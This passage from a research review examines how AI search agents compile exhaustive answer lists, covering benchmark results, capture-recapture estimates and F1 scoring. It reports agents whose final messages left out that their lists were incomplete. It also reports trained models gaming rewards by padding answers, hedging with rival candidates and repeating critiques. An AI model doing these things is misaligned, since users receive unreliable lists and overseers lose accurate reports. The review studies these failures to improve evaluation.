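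Keywords help a lot in the last two tasks, because a paper about kidney injury will usually mention it. By contrast, Opus 5.5 missed two thirds of the answers in the court rulings task, even though its sub-agents saw most of the text. It had found 80% of the answers when it judged 100 documents itself, so the misses may be partly due to the sub-agents being weaker readers.

Opus 5.5 also used keyword filters on some tasks, and these could hide evidence much as a harness does when it cuts tool results. In one drug-reaction run, each sub-agent saw only the first seven sentences that matched a keyword. One paper had 18 such sentences about a low platelet count, and the first seven linked the low count to COVID-19. A later passage described an antibiotic as a possible cause. The sub-agent did not open the paper and rated it 0.15, below the cutoff of 0.4.

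#### Accepting 5,161 uncertain items

After the sub-agents finish, the main agent has to combine their judgments. In the run on all the statements, the sub-agents marked 11,727 as contradicted and another 5,161 as possibly contradicted. Opus 5.5 inspected 30 of the possible contradictions, judged about 23 to be real, and added all 5,161 to its list.

According to the labels, only 26.4% of the uncertain statements were correct. Adding them raised recall from 68.0% to 79.7% but lowered precision from 67.5% to 54.9%, so F1 fell from about 68% to 65%. Opus 5.5 had judged 23 out of 30 correct in its sample, and chance can't plausibly explain the gap. Labeling mistakes explain some of it, but probably not all. In a small review of this agent's false positives on the task, 36% turned out to be labeling mistakes, and at that rate only about half of the uncertain statements would have been correct.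 Opus 5.5 therefore seems to have judged its sample too generously, which a larger sample would not have fixed.

#### A cheaper way to read everything

The researchers also wrote a simple program that gave every document to GPT-6-Luna, a cheap model, in batches of up to 20. The program's recall was 80.8%, close to that of Opus 5.5, and it cost $29 for the ten tasks. GPT-6.1-Sol cost $36, although it read only a small part of each collection. The agent's harness resends the earlier conversation with each call, which added up to 129 million tokens over the ten tasks.

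Precision was only 43.5%, so a stronger model would need to recheck the program's output. But its recall shows that the Codex agents could have missed less and still kept costs down. This applies only to closed collections, since no program can give a model every page on the web.

### Final messages that don't mention the gaps

A user who receives a list also needs to know how much the agent checked. Zhang and colleagues read the final message from each of the 300 runs on the half-size collections and noted whether the agent admitted that the list might be incomplete, mentioned only a limitation of the method (such as keyword filtering), or did neither.

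| Agent | Admitted possible gaps | Mentioned only a limitation | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 6 of 100 | 0 | 94 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 10 of 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72 of 100 | 27 | 1 |

In 184 of the 200 Codex runs, the final message did not say that the search was incomplete. Of the 16 that did, 14 were on the task with the most documents. One of these reported that "only 6,150 of 145,478 records were individually reviewed", which helps the user judge how far to trust the list.

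The prompt asked for a list in a file and did not ask about coverage, so the Codex agents followed their instructions. In some runs they also had few omissions to report. For example, GPT-6.1-Sol viewed most of the clinical notes and found 95.5% of the errors in them. But it mentioned gaps almost as rarely on tasks where it missed most of the answers. The user had asked for every matching document and would naturally assume that a list delivered without comment was complete.

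The comparison doesn't show whether the models or the harnesses caused the difference, because no model ran in both. Sub-agents may also make gaps easier to notice, since the main agent has to keep track of which batches have come back.

An agent's warning that its list may be incomplete can itself be misleading. In a run on the full set of programs, Opus 5.5 listed 501 as rejected and warned that the true number was probably somewhat higher. The judge had rejected 305. The agent's list included 294 of those, but the other 207 programs on it were ones the judge had accepted, so the user needed a warning about wrong items far more than one about missing items.

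### Recall on longer lists

In *MExAS*, the lists got longer as the collections grew. *ScholarQuest* (Pan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) varies the length of the list while the collection stays the same. Its test has 1,111 requests for computer science papers, each with between 5 and 200 correct answers. Three specialized search agents used the same database of papers and citation links.

| Correct papers | Requests | PaSa | SPAR | PaperScout |
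|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–25 | 457 | 35.2% | 33.8% | 40.5% |
| 26–50 | 218 | 31.9% | 30.7% | 37.1% |
| 51–100 | 225 | 26.7% | 24.2% | 30.4% |
| 101–150 | 130 | 26.5% | 23.9% | 28.1% |
| 151–200 | 81 | 23.5% | 20.5% | 27.8% |

(Average recall over everything the agent returned.)

The agents find more papers when there are more to find, but a smaller share of them. At these rates, PaperScout would find about 6 of 15 papers and about 49 of 175. A user who received the 49 papers would have a long list and no sign that about 126 more existed.

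The researchers sorted the requests into four types. Within each type, PaperScout's recall in its first 100 results was lower for lists of 51 to 100 papers than for the shortest lists, so a different mix of requests doesn't explain the decline. Labeling mistakes may explain some of it. Language models decided which papers counted as correct, and experts who checked a sample agreed that 86% were full matches. If the longer lists contain more doubtful papers, recall on them will look too low.

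The figures also don't show which agents chose to stop and which ran out of searches. Pan and colleagues attribute the difficulty partly to limited search budgets. In a separate comparison on 100 human-reviewed requests, general models could use up to 15 rounds with five tool calls in each. GPT-5.6-Sol made 64 calls per request on average and reached a recall of 64.8%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro made 32 and reached 41.5%. But GLM-5.3 made 51 calls, more than Gemini, and reached only 28.0%, so recall depends on more than the number of calls.

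### Estimating what is missing from two searches

An agent can use capture-recapture to estimate how much it has missed without knowing the full list. Ecologists use this method to estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals they catch, releasing them, and counting how many in a second catch carry marks.

Suppose one search finds 30 items and a second, independent search finds 24, of which 18 are also in the first list. The second search found 18 of the 30 items already known, or 60%. If it found the same share of all the items that exist, then its 24 items are 60% of the total, which must be 40. With $n_1$ and $n_2$ as the number of items each search found and $m$ as the number they share, the estimate is

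$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{30 \times 24}{18} = 40$$

The two searches found 36 different items between them, so about four are still missing. For small numbers, statisticians often prefer Chapman's version of the formula, which *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses to estimate how many cases went unreported:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1} - 1 = \frac{31 \times 25}{19} - 1 \approx 39.8$$

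Medical researchers have long used capture-recapture to estimate how many articles a literature search has missed. Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique to evaluate the completeness*, estimated that 160 relevant articles existed and that their searches had missed two. *Capture-mark-recapture to estimate the number of missed articles for systematic reviews* estimated that a review of trauma care that had found 40 articles had missed three (95% interval 0 to 6).

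#### When both searches miss the same items

The formula assumes that finding an item in one search doesn't make it more likely to turn up in the other. This assumption usually fails because famous items are easier to find than obscure ones in both searches.

Let $p_i$ and $q_i$ be the chances that the first and second searches find item $i$, with averages $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ over all $N$ items. For a reasonably long list, the estimate will be close to

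$$\hat{N} \approx \frac{N}{1 + \dfrac{\operatorname{cov}(p,q)}{\bar p\,\bar q}}$$

The covariance, $\operatorname{cov}(p,q)$, is positive when items that are easier for one search to find also tend to be easier for the other, and the estimate is then too low. Suppose the full list has 60 items, but 20 of them appear only on pages in a language that neither search used. The first search has a 0.75 chance of finding each of the other 40, and the second has a 0.6 chance. The searches will find about 30 and 24 items, with 18 in common, as before. The estimate is still 40, so the agent, with 36 distinct items, would conclude that it had found 90% of the list when it had found 60%.

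Two runs of one agent with one search engine probably share many such blind spots, and even different agents can share them. Pan and colleagues describe requests for which all three of their agents found none of the correct papers. One request was for work on remote replication (keeping copies of data at another site) but not local replication. The agents treated local replication as something to search for and found none of the eight correct papers. A second search is more informative if it works differently, for example by following citations instead of matching keywords, or by using another language.

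The estimate can also be too high. If one search covers Europe and the other covers Asia, their results will barely overlap, however thorough they are. Sub-agents that read separate batches therefore can't serve as two independent searches.

#### When the lists contain wrong items

Wrong items also distort the estimate. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) measured this in a large collection of computer-checked mathematics, where an index recorded all 88,003 uses of certain results. It used the index as the first search and a text search as the second. When the first list is complete, the estimate equals the true total divided by the second search's precision (the share of its matches that are correct). If a quarter of those matches are wrong, the estimate is a third too high, however many true items the second search missed.

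In one *MExAS* run on clinical notes, the formula overestimated the total because both searches made the same mistakes. Opus 5.5 had sub-agents read 2,338 notes twice, with new sub-agents and a new order the second time. The first pass flagged 241 notes as containing a medical error, the second flagged 195, and 174 were in both. From these counts, the formula gives a total of about 270, but only 90 notes contained an error according to the labels. The first sub-agents were told that perhaps half of the notes contained errors. The second group wasn't told this but still made many of the same mistakes, and both passes had flagged 71 of the 85 notes wrongly included in the final list.

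In its final message, Opus 5.5 cited the overlap between the passes as a sign that a few errors might remain, and it had in fact missed 3 of the 90. But it could not tell from the overlap that half of its list was wrong, because agreement between two similar readers is weak evidence that either is right. An agent should check the items before it uses the formula. After that, a small overlap between two broad searches is good evidence that the list is incomplete, but a large one is much weaker evidence of completeness.

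### Stopping rules in legal document review

Lawyers face the same problem when they have to hand over every relevant document in a lawsuit. In technology-assisted review, a program ranks the documents by likely relevance, people read from the top, and their decisions improve the ranking. The reviewers have to decide when to stop. Bin-Hezam and Stevenson (2023), in *Combining Counting Processes and Classification Improves a Stopping Rule*, describe the aim as reaching a chosen level of recall while reading as few documents as possible.

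*Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) sorts the rules into three groups:

- Sample-based rules use a random sample of documents, which people label, to estimate recall at each possible stopping point.
- Interventional rules change how the review selects documents, so that the ones people read anyway also provide an estimate of recall.
- Heuristic rules rely on signs that little is left, such as a long run of irrelevant documents.

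Sample-based rules are the usual choice when a court requires a statistical guarantee, but they can require a lot of reading. To estimate a recall of around 80% to within five points, reviewers need about 250 relevant documents in the sample. If 5% of the collection is relevant, they have to read about 5,000 documents to find that many.

*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) calls the countdown method seriously flawed. This method estimates the number of relevant documents from a sample and stops the review once that many have been found. If 10 documents in a sample of 200 are relevant, a collection of 10,000 should contain about 500, but the same sample could easily come from a collection with 400 or 650. If there were only 400, the reviewers would never reach their target and would read the whole collection. They would stop at 77% recall if there were 650, believing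 they had found everything. An agent that looks up how many items a list should have and stops at that number takes the same risk if the number is only an estimate.

A better stopping rule allows for uncertainty in the estimated total. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applies a form of capture-recapture and stops when estimated recall reaches a target such as 95%. The optimistic version divides the number of documents found by the best estimate of the total, and the conservative version divides by the upper end of that estimate's 95% interval. In the example with 36 items found, the best estimate is 40 and the upper end is about 45, so estimated recall is 90% in the optimistic version and about 80% in the conservative one. Both are below 95%, so the search would continue under either version. Neither version protects against items that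 every search misses.

These methods require a sample from a fixed collection, but the open web has no fixed list of pages to sample. When Pan and colleagues had people complete the answers to 100 of their requests, they used a rule that doesn't need a sample. Reviewers searched with new wordings and other terms for the same subject, followed citations in both directions, and assessed everything they found. They stopped only after a full round produced no new correct papers, changed no judgments and left no leads to follow. An agent could apply the same rule on the web. It would still miss anything these searches can't reach, but it would not treat a search as finished just because it had run out of ideas for one kind of query.

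## Answer lists that include items that do not belong

The longer an agent searches for missing items, the more candidates it has to judge, and it will judge some of them wrongly. It can avoid omissions by keeping every doubtful candidate, as Opus 5.5 did when it added 5,161 uncertain statements to its list. The user then has to find the wrong items.

### How wrong items get onto a list

An agent may list rival answers instead of choosing between them. In one example from Gupta and colleagues, an agent asked who won the 1994 World Cup answers "Brazil and Italy", the winner and the runner-up. In another of their examples, the agent gives the capital of Australia as "Canberra or Sydney".

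This differs from reporting two possibilities when the evidence leaves both open, as in the supplier example. One search would show which city is the capital of Australia, so an agent that names two cities leaves the user to check.

An agent may also include items outside the category in the question, such as Pluto in a list of the planets. Gupta and colleagues class this as a failure to recognize when to stop, but the mistake is in what the agent counts as a planet, and it could happen after one search or after fifty. One question in DeepSearchQA asks which US states had a road fatality rate below a threshold in two or more consecutive years. An agent that looks for any two years below the threshold would wrongly include a state that was below it only in 2001 and 2003.

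Some extra items are merely associated with the right ones. An agent asked which states border Maine may answer "New Hampshire and Vermont". Vermont is nearby and often appears in lists with Maine, but the two share no border. The agent in the invented vaccination example made a similar mistake when it included Fenmark because the country was rich.

Duplicates make a list too long even when every entry is right. An agent that collects countries from several sources might list both Swaziland and Eswatini, the old and new names of one country. Gupta and colleagues call this a common failure but don't report how often it happened. Some questions also come with rules for merging entries, such as one about which game consoles sold over 100 million units, where the agent must include all the variations in a console's family.

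Finally, the agent may collect the right candidates but fail to apply one of the question's conditions. GPT-5 Pro was asked which botanists with papers in a section of Oxford's Sherardian Library were never Sherardian Professor of Botany. It correctly identified the botanists in that section but didn't remove the ones who had held the post.

Skipping a filter can also remove right answers if the filter comes before a ranking step. Another question asks for cities with cheap housing, then for the five English ones with the most green space, then for the three of those with the highest employment, and finally for those without a clean air zone. Skipping the last step only adds cities, but skipping the first changes which cities make the top five, so expensive cities can push out ones that belong on the list.

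Gupta and colleagues give no counts for these types, and it is seldom possible to tell from a final answer which one occurred. They suggest that an agent adds Sydney to reduce the risk of being wrong, but it may equally do so because it read a page that gave the wrong capital. Telling these apart requires the agent's trajectory, which DeepSearchQA doesn't use.

### How DeepSearchQA scores a list

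DeepSearchQA contains 900 handwritten prompts in 17 fields. Some have a single answer, and others ask for a set, either every item that meets a condition or the answers to several sub-questions. Most name a year or a fixed source, such as a particular census, so that the right answer stays the same as the web changes.

To check the gold sets, three reviewers researched each question without seeing the original answer. The researchers then compared the reviewers' answers with the original. When the answers disagreed, the researchers decided whether the original was wrong, the reviewer was wrong, or the question was ambiguous, and they dropped the ambiguous questions.

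This procedure should catch most mistakes, but the reviewers could miss the same obscure item that the question writer missed. An agent that found the item would then lose credit for including it. Sources can also change after the check, so Gupta and colleagues recommend periodic manual reviews.

An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares each response with the gold set. It marks each gold item as present or absent and lists any "excessive answers", which are items in the response that are not in the gold set. The judge can make mistakes. Its instructions also have no separate category for items the agent described as doubtful.

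The judge's output places each response in one of four categories. As before, $S$ is the set of submitted items and $G$ is the gold set.

- Fully correct: the response contains every gold item and nothing else ($S = G$).
- Correct with extraneous answers: it contains every gold item and at least one wrong item.
- Partially correct: it contains some of the gold items but not all. It may also contain wrong items.
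- Fully incorrect: it contains no gold item.

When a question has one answer, "Brazil and Italy" counts as a failure even though Brazil is right.

*DeepSearchQA Evaluation for AI-Q Deep Researcher*, NVIDIA's guide to running the test on its own research agent, defines precision as the number of correct items divided by the total number of correct and excessive items. The judge checks each gold item once, so an item listed under two names lowers precision only if the judge fails to match the second name to the gold item and lists it as excessive.

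### Results from January 2026

Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, ran the evaluation independently of the researchers. Newer models have since replaced all those evaluated. Every column in the table except the last two gives a percentage of all responses. The "incomplete" column is 100 minus the sum of the three published categories.

| System | Fully correct | Complete, with extras | Incomplete | Fully incorrect | Mean F1 | Share of complete lists with extras |
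|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 66.1 | 10.3 | 13.7 | 10.0 | 81.9 | 13.5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 65.2 | 8.1 | 12.6 | 14.1 | 79.0 | 11.1% |
| GPT-5 | 59.4 | 6.6 | 14.1 | 19.9 | 73.2 | 9.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56.6 | 9.9 | 20.8 | 12.8 | 76.9 | 14.9% |
| o3 Deep Research | 44.2 | 11.7 | 23.9 | 20.1 | 66.5 | 21.0% |
| o4 Mini Deep Research | 40.4 | 7.8 | 27.7 | 24.2 | 61.8 | 16.2% |
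| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.9 | 5.9 | 22.9 | 45.3 | 43.0 | 18.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.0 | 4.2 | 21.2 | 50.7 | 40.2 | 14.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 2.9 | 16.8 | 64.3 | 27.9 | 15.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.8 | 1.9 | 14.3 | 71.0 | 22.2 | 12.9% |

The second column of figures counts responses that add wrong items only if they also contain every gold item. Claude Haiku 4.5 has the lowest rate, at 1.9%, and o3 Deep Research the highest, at 11.7%. But Haiku included every gold item on only about 15% of the questions, so few of its responses could be counted.

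A fairer comparison divides the responses with extras by all the responses that found every gold item. For Gemini Deep Research, this is

$$\frac{10.30}{66.09 + 10.30} \approx 13.5\%$$

On this measure, GPT-5 does best, at 9.9%, and Haiku comes third, at 12.9%, though Haiku's figure is much less certain because it rests on only about 130 responses. The gap between Gemini Deep Research and o3 Deep Research also grows, from 1.4 points to 7.5, and a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

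The comparison may still overstate how well a weak agent does, because such an agent finds every item mainly on easy questions, which probably have fewer plausible wrong answers.

#### Extras in incomplete lists

Neither measure counts wrong items in incomplete lists. The vaccination answer included two wrong countries, but it also missed Torvania, so it would be graded partially correct and would not count toward the rate of extraneous answers. If the agent had found Torvania and changed nothing else, the same two mistakes would have counted. An agent's rate of extraneous answers can therefore rise just because it has become better at searching.

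The published figures set limits on how common the problem was. Between 10.3% and 24.0% of Gemini Deep Research's responses contained at least one right item and at least one wrong one, whether or not they included every gold item. For o3 Deep Research, the range is 11.7% to 35.7%. The lower figures are correct if no incomplete list contained a wrong item, and the upper figures are correct if all of them did.

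Gupta and colleagues also sampled several responses per question. The share of questions answered fully correctly rose from 67.2% with one sample to 74.5% with two and 85.7% with eight. They don't explain how they chose among the samples. If they counted a question as solved when any of the samples was right, the agent can often produce a fully correct list but may not be able to identify which one it is.

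### Newer scores

Mean F1 has risen considerably since January, when the best score was 81.9. According to its announcement, Kimi K3, an open model that Kimi released in July 2026, scores 95.0, compared with 94.2 for Claude Fable 5 and 93.1 for Claude Opus 4.8. Progress near the top may already have slowed, since Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives 94.2 for Mythos 5 and 94.4 for the earlier Mythos Preview.

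These scores don't show how often the models add wrong items. An agent that found all ten items on every list but always added one wrong item would have a mean F1 of 95.2, even though none of its lists would be exactly right. Another agent could get 95% of the lists exactly right and score zero on the rest, for a mean of 95.0. DeepSearchQA has many short answers, so the first agent couldn't score that well on the test, but many mixtures of extras and omissions could produce the same mean.

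Developers rarely publish the breakdown. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's tests, gives only mean F1 for DeepSearchQA. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September 2026, no longer includes DeepSearchQA in its search section. *FALCA* (2026), a method for training search agents, also reports only F1. EvalScope, an open-source testing tool, adds average precision and recall. Precision is useful here because it accounts for wrong items in incomplete lists.

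OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, uses a stricter score in *DeepSearchQA search results* (2026). A response counts as correct only if it contains every expected item and no others. In the November snapshot, Claude Opus 5 with the Parallel search engine scored highest, with 574 of 745 responses correct (77.0%, 95% interval 73.9 to 79.9). The other 23% had an extra item, a missing item, or both.

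The 77.0% is not comparable with the F1 scores near 95 because the scoring is different and because OpenRouter's models read only excerpts from search results and couldn't open pages or run code. With the same search engine, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 42.7% with one search turn to 59.4% with up to five and 73.6% with up to 25. The extra searches could have found missing items or ruled out wrong ones, and the scores don't separate the two effects.

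OpenRouter describes one failed run in detail. The agent had to name the universities that appeared in three different QS rankings for 2021, and five qualified. It never searched specifically for the US ranking. It answered with Harvard and Yale, reported 55% confidence, and missed Columbia, Princeton and Stanford. Both of its answers were correct, so its precision was 100% and its recall was 40%.

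### When adding a doubtful item raises F1

With F1 scoring, an agent can improve its expected score by adding items that are more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose it submits $s$ items, of which $t$ are correct, and the gold set has $g$ items. Precision is $t/s$ and recall is $t/g$, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2t}{s+g}$$

Now suppose the agent adds an item that has a probability $p$ of being correct. The number submitted rises by one, and the number correct rises by $p$ on average, so the expected score becomes

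$$\frac{2(t+p)}{s+g+1}$$

This is higher than the old score when $(t+p)(s+g) > t(s+g+1)$, which simplifies to

$$p > \frac{t}{s+g} = \frac{F_1}{2}$$

Adding an item raises expected F1 when its chance of being correct is more than half the current F1. If 8 of 10 submitted items are correct and the gold set has 10 items, F1 is 0.80 and the threshold is 40%. Adding an item with a 45% chance of being correct raises expected F1 to about 0.805.

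Exact-match scoring, which gives credit only for a perfect list, has a higher threshold. If each item's chance of being correct is independent of the others, the agent is most likely to produce a perfect list when it includes every item that is more likely right than wrong, and no others. The threshold is then 50%, so the agent should leave out the 45% item.

The derivation assumes that the agent knows $t$ and $g$, but a real agent knows neither. If only $t$ is unknown, the same steps work with the expected number of correct items, and the threshold is half the expected F1. The rule becomes approximate when $g$ is unknown, because the gold set is larger if the doubtful item belongs to it. In the example, if the gold set has 10 items without the doubtful one and 11 with it, the threshold moves only from 40% to 40.4%. A bigger practical problem is that the agent may misjudge $p$.

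#### Bad lists make guessing cheaper

The threshold for adding an item is lower when the list's score is lower. The university answer had two correct items out of five, for an F1 of 0.57, so adding any university with more than a 29% chance of qualifying would have raised its expected F1. If an agent has no correct items yet, any guess with some chance of being right raises its expected F1.

The earlier rule for guessing gave 1 point for a right answer and deducted $\lambda$ for a wrong one, so answering made sense when $p$ was more than $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. Setting this threshold equal to the F1 threshold, $F_1/2$, gives $\lambda = F_1/(2-F_1)$ as the implicit penalty for a wrong item under F1 scoring.

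| F1 of the list so far | Chance an item needs | Implied cost of a wrong item, if a right one is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20% | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 30% | 0.43 |
| 0.8 | 40% | 0.67 |
| 1.0 | 50% | 1.00 |

For most users, a list that is already bad needs more care, but F1 scoring penalizes further wrong items less. The threshold for including an item also falls lower on partly correct lists than the average F1 suggests. Gemini Deep Research averaged an F1 of 0.82 overall, but most of that came from perfect answers. Among its partly correct responses, mean F1 works out at about 0.66, which corresponds to a threshold of about 33%.

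Adding a few doubtful items can change a list a lot while barely changing its F1 score. Suppose 16 of an agent's 20 submitted items are correct and the gold set has 20 items. The agent then adds eight more, each with a 45% chance of being right. On average, recall rises from 80% to 98% and F1 from 0.80 to about 0.82, but precision falls from 80% to 70% and the number of wrong items more than doubles, from 4 to 8.4. A researcher who plans to check every entry may prefer the longer list, but someone who intends to use it without checking probably won't.

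#### Single answers and weighted scores

F1 would encourage listing competing answers even more if it applied unchanged to questions with one answer. If one of the two is correct, "Brazil and Italy" has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 0.67. An agent that was 60% sure of Brazil would have an expected F1 of 0.60 if it answered "Brazil" alone, so it would do better to name both. DeepSearchQA's special rule removes this incentive by scoring the double answer as a failure. A developer who calculates F1 from the judge's output without applying that rule restores the incentive.

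A weighted version of F1 can also raise the threshold. The general form is

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,t}{s+\beta^2 g}$$

With $\beta$ below 1, precision matters more than recall. The same derivation shows that an item is worth adding when $p$ is more than $F_\beta/(1+\beta^2)$. With $\beta = 0.5$ and a score of 0.80, the item needs a 64% chance of being right, compared with 40% with F1. With $\beta = 2$, which favors recall, 16% is enough. Choosing $\beta$ means deciding how much a wrong item harms the user compared with a missing one, a decision that ordinary F1 leaves implicit.

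### Rare targets

Even an agent that never guesses will produce a list full of wrong items if qualifying items are rare and it has to judge many candidates. Let $\pi$ be the share of candidates that qualify, $r$ the share of those that the agent accepts, and $f$ the share of the others that it accepts by mistake. Precision is then

$$P = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose the agent accepts 95% of the documents that qualify and 5% of those that don't. If half of 1,000 documents qualify, it accepts 475 that qualify and 25 that don't, so its precision is 95%. If only 50 qualify and 950 don't, it accepts about 48 of each, so half of its list is wrong.

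| Share of candidates that qualify | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 1% | 16% |

(Recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5% in every row.)

The agent judges each document equally well in every row. To keep precision at 95% when one document in twenty qualifies, it would have to cut its false-positive rate from 5% to about 0.26%. In principle, it could do this by keeping only documents that pass two independent checks, each as accurate as the current one. Precision would return to 95%, and recall would fall to about 90%. But checks by similar models are rarely independent, as the overlapping mistakes on the clinical notes showed.

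The same calculation helps to interpret the low precision that Zhang and colleagues found. Their agents' scores on the small samples, where half of the documents were targets, imply a false-positive rate of about 7%. If the agents had accepted targets and other documents at the same rates in the large collections, where targets were much rarer, their precision would have been roughly 34% to 55%. It was between 61% and 65%, so the agents wrongly accepted a smaller share of documents when they searched than when they judged the samples. The comparison is rough because it uses averages over ten different tasks, but it suggests that the rarity of targets alone could explain the fall in precision.

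On the open web, the share of candidates that qualify probably falls as a search goes on, because the first queries tend to find the obvious items and later ones bring in borderline cases and near misses. If so, an agent that applies the same standard throughout will add a growing proportion of wrong items. It needs stronger evidence for later candidates than for early ones, unless the later ones come from an equally selective source.

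### Whether training teaches agents to list several candidates

Developers often train search agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and behavior that earns a high score becomes more likely. If the score depends only on whether the right answer appears somewhere in the response, adding more candidates can raise the score but never lower it. Several experiments show models learning to add extra candidates, although most used small models.

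*R1-Searcher* (2025) compared three rewards for a search agent based on Qwen-2.5-7B. One gave credit to any response that contained the gold answer, and the model trained on it often wrote long responses that included irrelevant material along with the correct answer. Of the other two rewards, F1 worked better than exact match, which may have been too strict for open-ended answers.

*MaskSearch* (2025) found the same problem when it rewarded an agent for the share of the gold answer's tokens that appeared in its response. The agent padded its answers with irrelevant information. A length penalty made the answers much shorter, but the agent then used the limited space to list candidate answers. Using a model to judge the answers largely solved the problem and gave much better results than either of the other rewards.

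The length penalty removes padding but does little to reduce hedging, because listing rival names adds very few words. For example, "Canberra or Sydney" is only two words longer than "Canberra".

#### Varying the penalty for wrong answers

The most direct evidence comes from *A²Search* (2025), which trains agents on questions that may have several valid answers. For a response with at least one match, its reward works out to

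$$R = (1-\alpha) + \alpha F_1$$

where $\alpha$ controls how much an imperfect F1 costs. With $\alpha = 0.2$, a response with one match earns at least 0.8 however many wrong answers come with it. The model quickly learned to list many answers to make sure that one matched. With $\alpha = 0.8$, it gave almost exactly one answer throughout training. With $\alpha = 0.4$, it settled on a moderate number.

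Suppose a question has one right answer, the agent has five candidates that certainly include it, and its top candidate has a 60% chance of being right. A response with no match gets zero reward. Naming only the top candidate then has an expected reward of 0.60 for any $\alpha$. Listing all five gives an F1 of 0.33, for a reward of 0.87 when $\alpha$ is 0.2 but only 0.47 when it is 0.8. The agent's evidence is the same in both cases, so the value of $\alpha$ determines whether listing all five is better.

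This is good evidence that a reward can cause over-inclusion, because changing the penalty in the experiment changed the number of answers. It also shows a drawback of a heavy penalty, since an agent that always gives one answer will miss the others when a question has several.

#### Similar results outside answer lists

Models also learn to submit too much in other tasks when the reward measures only recall. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) trained a model to choose chemistry tools and rewarded every correct tool call, with no deduction for unnecessary ones. Recall reached 98.25%, but precision fell to 19.70%. The model made an average of 18.33 calls per question, about half of them repeats, when an average of 3.15 were needed. In 97% of runs, it used up its calls without answering. When the reward was F1 instead, the number of calls stayed within 0.1 of the number needed.

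*Eat Your Precision* (2026) describes the same weakness in rewards based on rubrics, which are checklists of points a good answer should contain. These rewards usually measure the share of points that the response covers, so low-quality additions do not lower the reward. The paper's proposed method, FORK, splits the response into small units and measures the share that are both necessary and correct. The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of that share and the checklist coverage, much like the weighted F1 above.

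A precision term can also fail if the grader doesn't recognize duplicates. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to write critiques and rewarded it for matching critiques by people. With a reward based on recall, the model wrote too many critiques. The researchers switched to an F1-based reward, but after longer training the model began to repeat identical critiques, and its reward rose while its judgments got worse. They then told the grader to check for repeated arguments first. A search agent trained with a judge that misses duplicates might learn to list one item under several names.

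#### What F1 rewards leave in place

Using F1 as a training reward discourages agents from padding their lists heavily, but the threshold derived above still applies. If an agent's list has an F1 of 0.80, adding an item with a 45% chance of being right raises the score on average, so training on F1 should gradually lead agents to add such items more often. The experiment with chemistry tools wouldn't reveal this, because the model there could learn which calls a question needed and was seldom left in real doubt. Testing this would require a model that is uncertain about many items and a record of how likely each one was to be right.

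Some rewards make answers longer without producing hedging. In *SanSi* (2026), training with one reward raised the average answer length from 2.6 to 3.6 words, and training with another raised it to 5.5. Most of the extra text was harmless detail, such as "Dr. Socrates (1935)" where the gold answer was only the film's title. The grader classed at most 0.7% of answers as hedged under any of the rewards. Answer length is therefore a poor measure of over-inclusion, and researchers need to count separate candidates.

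These experiments show that training can teach over-inclusion, but none of them included the agents in the January results. The higher rate of extras from o3 Deep Research could come from its reward, its prompt, the pages it read, or its tendency to skip filters. A developer could test whether the reward is responsible by giving the same questions and retrieved pages to versions of a model saved at different points in training. If later versions submitted more items that the pages didn't support, training would be the likely cause.

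## Grading the final answer, its citations and its claims of having checked

Every precision and F1 score above depends on how a grader matched submitted items to the gold set. Graders make mistakes, and some of these make the more thorough of two agents look worse.

### From a reply to a score

Grading a list usually takes four steps:

1. Extract the answer items from the rest of the reply.
2. Match them to the gold set.
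3. Count what is left over. A submitted item with no match is an extra, and a gold item with no match is an omission.
4. If the reply cites sources, test whether each one supports the claim next to it.

A scorer can extract the wrong answer if it counts any mention as an answer. An agent that considers Torvania and rules it out would still get credit for it. The kernel-trace researchers avoided this by reading only the answer field. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, audited a looser grader from a test on financial documents. That grader passed a text answer if it contained the gold answer anywhere, and a numeric answer if any number in it was close enough, so an agent that gave three figures would pass if one of them was right.

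The same grader was too strict about wording. It failed "$8.4M" when the gold answer was "$8.4 million", and some answers that gave a company's stock ticker instead of its legal name. When Sánchez added such equivalents, 46 of about 1,470 results changed from wrong to right. A more permissive matcher can only change results in that direction, so the count doesn't show how many wrong answers it would also accept.

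An LLM judge handles variations in wording better than fixed rules do. *KnowledgeBerg* (2026), a test of how completely models know a subject, uses both. Its rules first match items that differ only in capitals, spacing or final punctuation. A judge then reviews the rest, with instructions to accept translations, abbreviations and small misspellings, reject different things with similar names, and answer no when unsure. Finally, the grader pairs items one to one. If an agent lists both Swaziland and Eswatini, only one can match, and the other counts as an extra.

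The gap between models also depends on how the grader treats missing list items. Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *CMASS*, adapted questions from four existing tests to one fixed collection of 553 million documents. With exact-match scoring on the 71 questions from DeepSearchQA, GPT-6.1 Sol got 90.1% right, Qwen 3.5 9B 39.4% and Gemma 4 31B 38.0%. Accepting incomplete lists that had no wrong items added 2.8 percentage points for Sol, 14.1 for Qwen and 15.5 for Gemma. Qwen and Gemma each still failed 33 questions because they gave a wrong item or no answer.

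### When the gold set leaves out a valid item

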